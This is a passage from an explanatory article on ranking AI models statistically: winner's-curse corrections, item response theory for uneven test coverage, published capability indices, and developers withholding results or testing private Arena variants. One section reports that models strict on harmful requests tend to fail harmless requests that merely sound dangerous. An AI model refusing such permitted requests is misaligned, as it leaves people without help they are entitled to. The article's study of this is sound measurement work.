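| 10 | 86.0% | 77.8% | 2.2 points too low |
| 100 | 89.4% | 81.8% | 1.8 points too high |

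The bound subtracts a similar amount in each row, but the inflation grows with the number of models. With about 30 models, the two would roughly cancel out by coincidence. With 100, even the lower bound is too high. An evaluator can prevent this by using a wider margin that allows for 100 comparisons (a z of 3.48), but the bound then falls to about 74%, which is 6 points too low.

This is not a fault in the method, because a lower bound is meant to be below the true value, and a wider margin makes that more likely. An estimate of the winner's performance, however, should be too high about as often as too low.

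### Subtracting the inflation directly

Xu and colleagues' RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report) estimates the inflation and subtracts it. Like Multiple Comparisons with the Best, it uses a bootstrap, but each random draw contains fewer items than the benchmark.

For a benchmark with N items, Xu and colleagues draw m = N^0.9 at a time, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 items. They rank the models on each draw and compare the winner's score on it with the same model's score on the full benchmark. The winner usually did better on the draw, because luck in the draw helped it win. After 5,000 draws, the adjustment is

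√(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the draw − its score on all N items)

The square root adjusts for the larger chance errors in smaller draws. Drawing fewer than N items matters when models are nearly tied. Two equally good models will usually have slightly different scores by chance. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws all N items, underestimates the inflation because it resamples as if that gap were real. In a smaller draw, the new chance errors are large enough to outweigh the original gap.

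Xu and colleagues applied this adjustment to SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 systems on 500 software tasks. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the 0.9-point adjustment lowers both to 78.3%. The adjustment is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

The same draws show how uncertain first place is. The top three systems came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of them. The leading tier of 13 systems grows to 29 if each system's range of ranks has to cover 99% of the draws instead of 80%. It shrinks to four if results on tasks from the same code repository are treated as correlated, although the adjustment to the top score barely changes.

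Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The smallest adjustment was on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, and the largest was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. The leading tier included more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, which wasn't used to choose the winner. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it. Halving the number of items makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large, so full benchmarks have less of it. The adjustment worked better on some benchmarks than on others. It cut the error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified,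 but only from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench instruction following.

The method can also subtract too much. In a simulation of two models with true pass rates of 50% and 60%, the better one nearly always won on merit. Its score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted about 0.18 points.

A bigger problem for uneven coverage is that RULER requires a result for every model on every task. For SWE-bench Pro, Xu and colleagues kept only the 395 tasks on which every system had a result. Models A and B have no items in common, so keeping only shared items would leave nothing to compare.

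Resampling each model's items separately would avoid that requirement, but RULER would still calculate one adjustment for each position in the ranking. This is reasonable when all the models were tested on the same items. But if A and B were equally good, an adjustment of 2 points for first place would be right only on average. It would be far too large when A won and too small when B did.

### Shrinkage, retesting and selective inference

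Smith and Winkler proposed shrinkage as the remedy. Unlike RULER, it makes a larger adjustment to models that have had less testing.

Shrinkage has a strong theoretical justification. If the prior is correct, the posterior mean is right on average for any set of observed scores, including those in which the model came first. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, explains when this argument holds. Shrinkage needs no further correction when a company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, but it does when the company tests one change repeatedly and estimates its effect from only the successful tests. By the same reasoning, shrinkage can correct for choosing the best of many models, but not for a developer reporting only the best of several runs of one model.

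Ordinary shrinkage also takes more off a score the further it is above the average, which penalises a model that really is exceptional. Mudd and colleagues weaken the shrinkage for extreme scores, so that it approaches zero as scores get further from the average. They weaken it less for models with large standard errors, so a high score on a short test still drops substantially.

Xu and colleagues compared shrinkage with other corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks, each with 173 models and 472 tasks. They based the simulation on SWE-bench Verified and knew each model's true pass rate. The sample-splitting method in the table repeatedly ranks models on half of the tasks, measures how far the winner's score falls on the other half, and scales that drop to the full benchmark.

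| Correction | Average overstatement of the winner's score | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| RULER's bootstrap | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Sample splitting removed nearly all of the average inflation, but its adjustments varied more across benchmarks than RULER's did, so RULER had a lower root-mean-square error, which includes random as well as systematic error. Most of the remaining error is sampling noise, which no correction can remove.

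Shrinkage did worst, removing only 22% of the inflation. This is probably because its prior was fitted to all 173 models, whose abilities varied widely, so it treated large differences as common and adjusted scores very little, although the few models competing for first place were nearly equal. A prior fitted only to leading models might have done better, but the evaluator would first have to decide which models count as leading. The simulation also gave every model the same tasks, so it didn't test the situation in which shrinkage should help most.

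The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new items and report only the new result. Those items had no influence on which model won, so the new score is unbiased. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and the system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

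Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias in the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Retesting B on 30 new items would likewise remove the winner's curse, but if B's true pass rate were 92%, the new score would still have a standard error of 5 points.

New data do not help if the estimation method is biased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates matching refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random placement achieved. A common method, which uses a statistical model to predict the results of placements that never happened, still estimated gains of about 60%. The paper also shows that such false gains can remain even when the data are split and separate models are fitted for choosing a policy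 and for evaluating it. A leaderboard that filled its gaps with predicted scores might have the same problem, even if it predicted the winner's scores again from new data. Using the observed pass rate on randomly chosen items avoids this problem.

Selective inference instead estimates the winner's true pass rate from its score, given that the model won. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a method from work by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey that treats the winner's score as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true pass rate that would make the winner's actual score the median of the remaining curve.

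With a standard error of 3.3 points and A's 92.0% as the cut-off, this correction lowers B's score only from 96.7% to about 96.3%. If A had scored 96.0%, the same calculation would put B at about 86%. A narrow win is weak evidence, but a 10-point correction is hard to justify when B's own results haven't changed. The confidence intervals can also become extremely wide when the leaders are close, so Andrews and colleagues developed a hybrid method that limits their width, although Berman and colleagues found its intervals too cautious in some simulations. The bell curve also approximates B's score poorly, because 30 items are too few at such a high pass rate.

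### An accurate score or a good choice

Berman and colleagues compared these corrections for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best results. They distinguish three quantities that a decision-maker might care about:

- the winner's observed score minus its own true performance
- the winner's observed score minus the best option's true performance
- the best option's true performance minus the winner's, which is the regret

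Suppose B wins with a score of 96.7%, but the true pass rates are 90% for B and 93% for A. B's score is then 6.7 points above its own true rate and 3.7 points above A's. The difference, 3 points, is what a buyer loses by picking B instead of A. The same subtraction gives the buyer's loss whatever the scores and true rates are. Correcting B's score afterwards would give the buyer a better forecast, but would not recover those 3 points.

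No correction was best for everything in their simulations. The most realistic simulation used data from an online testing platform, with 5,700 visitors divided equally among two to ten options, most of them no better than the starting version. With few options, cross-fitting was best at removing average bias. This method picks a winner on one half of the data, scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few options, and a bootstrap did best with more. The uncorrected averages were always best for choosing an option.

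Cross-fitting does worse at choosing because each choice uses only half of the data. For two options whose true performance differs by Δ, the expected regret from choosing the higher observed average is

Δ × Φ(−Δ / standard error of the difference)

where Φ gives the chance that a standard normal draw is below a given value. Suppose two models have true pass rates of 84% and 80% and have each faced 100 items. Choosing the higher score has an expected regret of 0.9 points. Holding back half of the items to get an unbiased score raises it to 1.2.

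Hu and Tang also found that more careful measurement did not improve selection. They tested two stricter rules for accepting rewritten instructions, one of which required a rewrite to win again on the other half of the items. Neither rule produced better final instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

The success of uncorrected averages in Berman and colleagues' simulations doesn't carry over to uneven coverage, because the simulations gave every option the same number of observations, which made all the scores about equally reliable. When some models are tested on 50 items and others on 2,000, the highest average often belongs to a model that got lucky on a short test. A lower bound or a shrinkage estimate can then improve the choice of model itself.

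A buyer can still use one number to choose a model and another to predict its performance. A buyer who picks Model A for its lower bound of 89.3% should expect it to pass about 92% of similar items, because A has been tested enough that its score needs little correction. If the buyer picks Model B instead, they should expect considerably less than 96.7%, because a high score on 30 items is probably partly due to luck.

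## Adjusting for the difficulty of the items each model faced

Model A's estimated pass rate of about 92% applies only to items like those in its test, so it is not directly comparable to a pass rate on easier or harder items.

Suppose Model G passes 27 of 30 easy items and Model H passes 18 of 30 hard ones. G leads on pass rate, 90% to 60%, and on the Wilson lower bound, 74.4% to 42.3%. If each model faced 3,000 such items and passed the same share as before, the lower bounds would be 88.9% and 58.2%. Those figures are precise, but G's measures performance on easy items and H's on hard ones, so comparing them tells a buyer little about which model would do better on the same work.

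Schools and examination boards have long had to compare students who sit different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. AI evaluators apply the same method, treating models as the students and test items as the questions.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. Each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a pass is

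1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model passes half of the items whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% of items one unit easier, and 88% of items two units easier. In Kang's example, a system with an ability of 2.0 passes 73% of items of difficulty 1.0, and a system with an ability of −0.5 passes the same share of items of difficulty −1.5, because the easier items completely offset its lower ability.

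If all of a model's items have the same difficulty, its pass rate p gives its ability directly:

θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the evaluators know that the easy items have a difficulty of −2 and the hard ones a difficulty of +1. G's ability is then −2 + 2.2, or about 0.2, and H's is 1 + 0.4, or about 1.4, so H is the more able model. The formula predicts that G would pass about 31% of the hard items and H about 97% of the easy ones.

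The standard error of an ability estimate is

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the items)

which comes to 0.61 for G and 0.37 for H. On the pass-rate scale, G's score has the smaller error (5.5 points against 8.9). The order reverses because a model that passes nearly everything could be slightly or far above the level of its test, and its pass rate would hardly change. G would need 80 easy items to match the precision that H gets from 30 hard ones.

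| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Items passed | 27 of 30 easy | 18 of 30 hard |
| Pass rate | 90% | 60% |
| Wilson lower bound on pass rate | 74.4% | 42.3% |
| Ability | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Standard error of ability | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 95% lower bound on ability | −1.0 | 0.7 |

G ranks first on both pass-rate measures, and H ranks first on both ability measures. Ranking by the lower bound widens H's lead from 1.2 units to 1.7 because it penalises G for facing items that were too easy for it. The order is still uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 0.2-unit lead for G to a 2.6-unit lead for H.

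The adjustment can also reverse the order of Models A and B. Suppose again that A passed 98% of 250 easy items and 86% of 250 hard ones, and that all 30 of B's items were easy. Judging by A's results, the hard items are 2.1 units more difficult than the easy ones on the Rasch scale. B passed 29 of its 30 items, so the Rasch model predicts that it would pass 78% of the hard items and 87.5% of a test like A's, below A's 92%. Converting the ends of B's Wilson interval in the same way gives a range of 61% to 97% for its score on that test.

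### Fitting an incomplete table

Evaluators rarely know the difficulties in advance, so they usually have to estimate them from the same results. This requires some models to have faced both easy and hard items. Suppose Model J has passed 49 of 60 easy items and 11 of 60 hard ones. The Rasch formula puts J 1.5 units above the easy items and 1.5 units below the hard ones, so the hard items are 3 units harder.

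Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the results determine only the differences between these values. The evaluator therefore fixes one value by convention. Setting the difficulty of the easy items to −2 puts the hard items at +1 and gives G and H the abilities in the table.

Larger tables need a computer. One common method starts from a guess, holds the difficulties fixed, and finds the abilities that make the observed results most probable. It then holds the abilities fixed, updates the difficulties, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The quantity it maximises is the sum of

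x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

over all the model-item pairs that somebody has tested, where P is the predicted chance of a pass and x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Untested pairs don't enter the sum, so nobody has to guess their results.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a to each item:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. An item with discrimination a and chance of a pass P contributes a² × P(1 − P) to the precision of an ability estimate, so an item with a discrimination of 2 can add as much precision as four items with a discrimination of 1.

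The choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models can alter a ranking even when coverage is complete. If all AI models face the same items, Rasch ability and pass rate rank them in the same order. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows that under the two-parameter model, the order depends instead on a weighted pass rate in which more discriminating items count for more. An AI model can then pass fewer items than another and still rank above it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both versions to results from up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

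A model that passes every item has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits its results better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this by using a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which pulls every estimate towards the average. With the difficulties above, this prior would move G to 0.14 and H to 1.24. A model that passed all 30 easy items would get 1.19 and rank just behind H.

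### Results on simulated and real data

In Kang's simulation of security products, averages had a correlation of 0.809 with the true order. They moved one product from third place to first and another from second to fifth. A two-parameter model fitted to the same results recovered the true order in all 20 repetitions.

Kang also varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the spread of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 units, for 150 combinations in all. When the gaps depended on difficulty, the lowest correlation was 0.24 for averages and 0.993 for the item response model. When the gaps were random, the lowest correlation for averages was 0.77.

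Kang generated the data from a two-parameter model and then fitted the same kind of model to them. The simulations therefore show how well the method works when its assumptions are true, which is the most favourable case. Each system also had at least 100 trials on every item it faced, so random error was small. Kang acknowledges that the method still needs to be tested on real results.

On real scores, the advantage is much smaller. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering 10.3% of the possible pairings. They hid some benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and checked how well the ranking predicted the order on the hidden ones. On one selection of models and benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.840 when they fitted a difficulty curve to each benchmark and 0.827 when they averaged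 standardised scores. On a broader selection, the correlations were 0.799 and 0.765.

Standardised averaging is a stronger competitor than the raw averages in Kang's simulations because it measures each score against the benchmark's average, which removes part of the difference in difficulty. It can still underrate a model on a benchmark that only strong models report, because it compares the model only with them. Lin and Lin had no true ranking to compare against. A model's rank on a hidden benchmark also depends on chance and special skills, so even a perfect method would not have reached a correlation of 1.

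Outside AI, *Reverse Item Response Theory for Sparsity-Robust Ranking in Fragmented Cancer Drug-Response Matrices* (2026) took real drug-response data and removed 20% to 60% of the results. An item response model beat averaging by 0.01 to 0.10 in rank correlation. But the paper compared both methods against the ranking that an item response model gave on the full data, which favours the item response model.

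### When nothing links the tests

If Model J had not faced both sets of items, G and H could not be compared, because any gap in difficulty between the two sets would fit the results equally well. H would be ahead if the gap were more than 1.8 units, and G would be ahead if it were less.

A program would probably still print an ability for each model, because most use priors. If the priors treat both sets of items alike, the program has no basis for attributing H's lower pass rate to harder items, so it ranks G first. The output looks like an adjusted ranking but has the same order as the raw pass rates. Models A and B also have no items in common, so comparing them depends entirely on other models that have faced items from both tests.

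*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that in education, the link is usually a set of questions that appear in several exams or a group of people who have taken several exams. Requiring a minimum number of results doesn't guarantee a link. Kang's simulations gave every system at least two items and every item at least three systems. Six systems could meet both conditions and still form two unlinked groups of three, each tested on its own two items.

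The links also have to measure the same thing in both places. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public leaderboards that shared their multiple-choice questions and 22 models. One leaderboard recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, and the other recorded only whether the model answered correctly. The 22 shared models tended to get higher ability estimates from the second leaderboard. A model that appears only on the second would therefore tend to look better than an equally good model that appears only on the first.

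### Uncertain difficulties

The standard errors for G and H were calculated as if the evaluators knew the difficulties exactly. But the 3-unit gap is estimated from J's 120 results and has a standard error of 0.47. All of that error carries over to the comparison of G and H, because each of them faced only one set.

| Standard error of H's lead over G | 30 items each | 3,000 items each |
|---|---|---|
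| Treating the difficulties as known | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Allowing for the error in the gap | 0.86 | 0.48 |

Ignoring the uncertainty in the difficulties makes the interval somewhat too narrow with 30 items each, and far too narrow with 3,000. In the second case, the interval for H's lead would run from 1.1 to 1.3 units, when it should run from 0.3 to 2.1. Testing G and H further on their own items could not reduce the uncertainty in the difficulties. To do that, the evaluator would have to give J more items or find other models that have faced both sets.

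In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in an item's estimated difficulty shrank with the square root of the number of distinct models, while the error in a model's estimated ability shrank with the square root of the number of items. Asking one model the same question many times can make its result more reliable, but does not increase the number of distinct models. Item difficulty is therefore harder to estimate precisely in AI evaluation, which usually has many items and few models, than in school exams, which have far more students than questions.

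Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, they chose the 25 items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items had only 28% of the discrimination first estimated, a winner's curse among items. Adding priors on the item parameters raised the figure to 68%.

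The choice of software matters too. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) used real results from 2,211 models and found that mirt, a standard program, failed to reach a solution on four of six benchmarks. In the same paper's simulations, py-irt, which Kang recommends, was substantially less accurate than the others.

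The final intervals should reflect the uncertainty in the item difficulties. A Bayesian evaluator can do this by drawing many plausible sets of abilities and difficulties together and calculating the gap between two models in each set. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) takes this approach for tests whose items change over time, and repeats the linking step in every draw. Treating linking error separately from the other errors would misstate the uncertainty, because both depend on the same item estimates.

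When the difficulty gap between the two sets is uncertain, the lower bounds of even correct intervals depend on which set's difficulty the evaluator fixed by convention. If the easy items are fixed at −2, the lower bounds are −1.0 for G and 0.2 for H. If the hard items are fixed at +1 instead, they are −1.3 and 0.7. H ranks above G either way, but the choice might change the order of closer models. The interval for the difference between two models is the same under both conventions, so it is a safer basis for ranking them.

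### Several abilities and leaked items

A single ability score is often a poor summary of safety. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for patterns across their eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

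Summarizing each model with a single ability is a more serious problem when coverage is uneven. Suppose one model has faced only harmful requests and another only harmless ones that sound dangerous. If high scores on both tests count as evidence of the same ability, a very strict model could get a high ability estimate from the first test, although it would probably fail much of the second. Estimating a separate ability for each kind of item avoids this error, but each estimate then rests on fewer items, and there is no direct evidence of an ability if the model has never faced that kind of item.

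The problem is milder in capability tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a single general ability for each of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A Claude model tested mainly on software would therefore probably get too high an ability estimate.

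Contamination also breaks the assumptions. A model that has seen test items during training finds them easier than other models of equal ability do, and this can distort comparisons even between models that never saw the items. If J had seen some of the hard items and passed 25 of 60 instead of 11, the estimated gap in difficulty would fall from 3.0 units to 1.8. H's lead over G would almost vanish, even though neither model's results had changed.

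Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined items whose official answer was wrong, where agreeing with the answer key is a bad sign. One model, which developers use to score other models' answers during training, agreed with the key on 78% of these items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider contamination and excessive tuning to the benchmark as explanations, but the two can't be told apart from the responses alone. Wrong answer keys also distort the scale directly, because an item looks harder than it is when strong models' correct answers are marked wrong.

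Nor does the fit correct for results that a developer withheld because they were bad.

### Indices from Epoch AI and CAISI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The index uses the two-parameter formula, but each "item" is a whole benchmark with a score between 0 and 100%. The benchmarks' discriminations differ widely. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on the WeirdML benchmark, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

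The error bars in Ho and colleagues' work showed how far an estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they don't correspond to any stated probability. The current index uses Bayesian methods to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and publishes a 90% credible interval for each model. Uncertainty about a benchmark's difficulty therefore widens the intervals of models whose estimates depend on it.

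Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. Ho and colleagues had warned that they were probably overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well. This matters most for new models, which could get too much credit for modest scores on them.

The index ranks models by its best estimate, the mean of each model's distribution. Ranking by the lower ends of its intervals would favor Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150. A model with an estimate of 152 and a lower end of 148 would fall below GPT-5, partly because Epoch AI happened to choose GPT-5 as a reference point.

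The intervals also leave out some sources of error. When a model has scores at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. But a model tested at more settings has more chances of a lucky score. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would lead the index to overestimate their models' capabilities.

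The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI models, applies the Rasch model to individual tasks because it is simple and predicts results well. In an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the Rasch model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks and published ability estimates with 95% intervals. The Rasch model assumes that all tasks have equal discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' tests are evidence against this assumption, but estimating a separate discrimination for every task would be unreliable with as few as 35 AI models.

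| | Ability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 1232 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 972 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 772 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 703 |

A lead of 200 points means about three times the odds of solving a given task. The models rank in the same order by either column. If their errors are independent, the bottom two models are too close to separate, because their 51-point difference has a margin of error of about 54 points. GPT-5.4 mini has the widest interval and is the only one of the four with no score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the nine main benchmarks.

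DeepSeek V4 Pro had attempted only some of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, so CAISI also used the fitted model to estimate its score on the full set, which came to 32%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats that figure without a margin of error, though nearly every other score in the same table has one. CAISI doesn't explain in either document how it calculates the intervals for ability, so readers can't tell whether the intervals account for uncertainty in the task difficulties.

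The second assessment fits cyber ability separately from overall ability. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was similar to GPT-5.2 overall, but on cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months after GPT-5.2.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, shows how such an index treats a model with very little coverage. It estimated the cyber ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks in developing software exploits, while the other models had faced more tasks in more areas. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 a wider interval and explained why.

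The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploits compared with other kinds of attack. The evaluators also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which is not part of that benchmark. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The models ranked in the same order on the exploit tasks.

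## What each rule rewards when developers choose what is tested

Developers run many of the tests themselves, and they choose which results to publish and which version of a model to enter. Confidence intervals and difficulty adjustments do not account for these choices. A developer can raise a model's rank by leaving out tests on which the model did badly, or by testing many versions and publishing only the highest score. How much either tactic helps depends on the ranking rule.

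### Leaving out bad results

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a developer publishes results for 600 of them. The model passed 540, or 90%. If it would have failed the other 400, its pass rate on the whole benchmark is 54%. If it would have passed them all, the rate is 94%. In general, if the published items make up a share r of the benchmark and the model passes a share p of them, its overall pass rate lies between

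rp and rp + (1 − r)

The lower figure is the worst-case bound. The gap between the two figures is 1 − r, the share of items without a result. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski.

More items of the kind already reported never narrow this range. If the benchmark had 100,000 items and the developer published 60,000 with the same pass rate, the Wilson interval would shrink from 87.3%–92.2% to 89.8%–90.2%, but the overall rate could still be anywhere from 54% to 94%. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that a larger sample doesn't help because the old gaps remain and the new data have gaps too. Ranking by ordinary lower bounds would still raise the model's score from 87.3% to 89.8%.

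Treating 90% as the model's overall score assumes that it would have done equally well on the missing items, which is wrong when items are not missing at random. An evaluator can instead make an assumption between this one and the worst case. For example, if the model would do no better on the missing items and at most 20 points worse, its overall score is between 82% and 90%. The evaluator would then have to justify the 20-point limit.

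Model B passed 29 of its 30 published items. If its developer ran 100 items and published the 30 that suited it, the worst-case bound is 29%, while the ordinary lower bound is 83.3%. An outsider can calculate the worst-case bound only by knowing about the other 70 items, which requires a list of tests fixed in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in how they report chemical and biological tests, and suggests that they publicly register, before testing, examples of results that would indicate a substantial increase in risk. A register of planned tests would also show which results were missing.

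For a test of dangerous abilities, the cautious assumption is that the model would have passed every missing item, so a regulator would use the 94%.

Ranking by worst-case bounds is severe when many results are missing. A model that passed 55% of the whole benchmark would rank above one that passed 90% of the tests it reported, if those made up only 60% of the benchmark, because counting the unreported tests as failures lowers its score to 54%. A developer could avoid this penalty by publishing the remaining results, if it has them.

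### Assuming the worst of silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why hiding results can be pointless when others assume the worst. Suppose models' scores on a multilingual test are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie.

If buyers assume that a model with no published score would score 50%, every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. The remaining unpublished scores then average 25%. Once buyers realise this, developers with scores above 25% also gain by publishing. This repeats until only developers with the worst scores have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers who assume the worst about unpublished scores turn out to be right.

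An ordinary lower-bound rule gives a model with no results a lower bound of zero, but it doesn't apply the same pessimism to untested categories when a model has thousands of results in others.

The argument weakens when proving a score is expensive. Suppose a credible test costs a developer as much as it would gain from c extra points. If only models below some score t stay silent, buyers will expect a silent model to score t/2. A developer whose model scores exactly t gains t/2 points by publishing, so the threshold is where

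t/2 = c, or t = 2c

If the test costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers with scores below 20% don't publish them. If it costs 50 points or more, nobody publishes, so readers can't infer anything about a model's quality from a missing score. The price of testing agents could therefore keep small developers' good models out of a ranking.

Silence is also harder to interpret when some developers never ran the test. Suppose this is true of a share u of them, for reasons unrelated to their models' scores. The other developers can then hide among them. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with scores below

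√u / (1 + √u)

do better to stay silent. If a quarter of developers never ran the test, the threshold is 33%, which is also the average for all silent models. The untested ones average 50% and the ones whose developers are hiding results average 17%, but buyers cannot tell them apart.

A leaderboard can remove the incentive to hide bad results by scoring every missing result as zero, but this also treats untested models as complete failures. The rule is fairer for a short list of required tests that every developer can afford to run, or that the leaderboard runs itself. If it were applied to all public benchmarks, the ranking would mainly reflect how many tests each model had taken, because most combinations of model and test have no published score.

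*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points to clinical trials and aviation, where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep information more reliable than private incentives would. These industries don't rely on buyers to interpret missing results correctly.

### Private variants on Arena

In best-of-N submission, a developer tests N variants of a model and publishes only the one that scores highest. According to *SOTA or Luck?*, sorting models by score favors those whose errors happened to raise their scores, even without best-of-N submission. Testing more variants gives a developer more chances at such an error.

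Singh and colleagues found that Arena let developers test unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the version they preferred. From January to March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

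In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants. In their experiment on Arena itself, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within ordinary statistical noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

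Arena also disputed the size of the effect. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note with the same objections, argues that the simulation mixed up gains from chance with gains from variants that really are better, and that helping developers find those variants is part of a benchmark's purpose.

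An independent estimate supports Arena's figure for the gain from chance alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 Arena matches, with a median of 163 per model. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants gained 45 points. At 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch, the projected gain was 10 points.

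The highest of 27 independent scores averages 2.0 standard errors above the mean, and the highest of 50 averages 2.2. Messing's projection and Arena's calculation therefore both imply a standard error of about 5 points per variant. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, nearly all of that variation would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

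A 10-point gain makes little difference to users, who would prefer the model to a previously equal rival in about 51% of votes. But it can change the model's rank. In the Arena data that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, only 13 points separated second place from seventh.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

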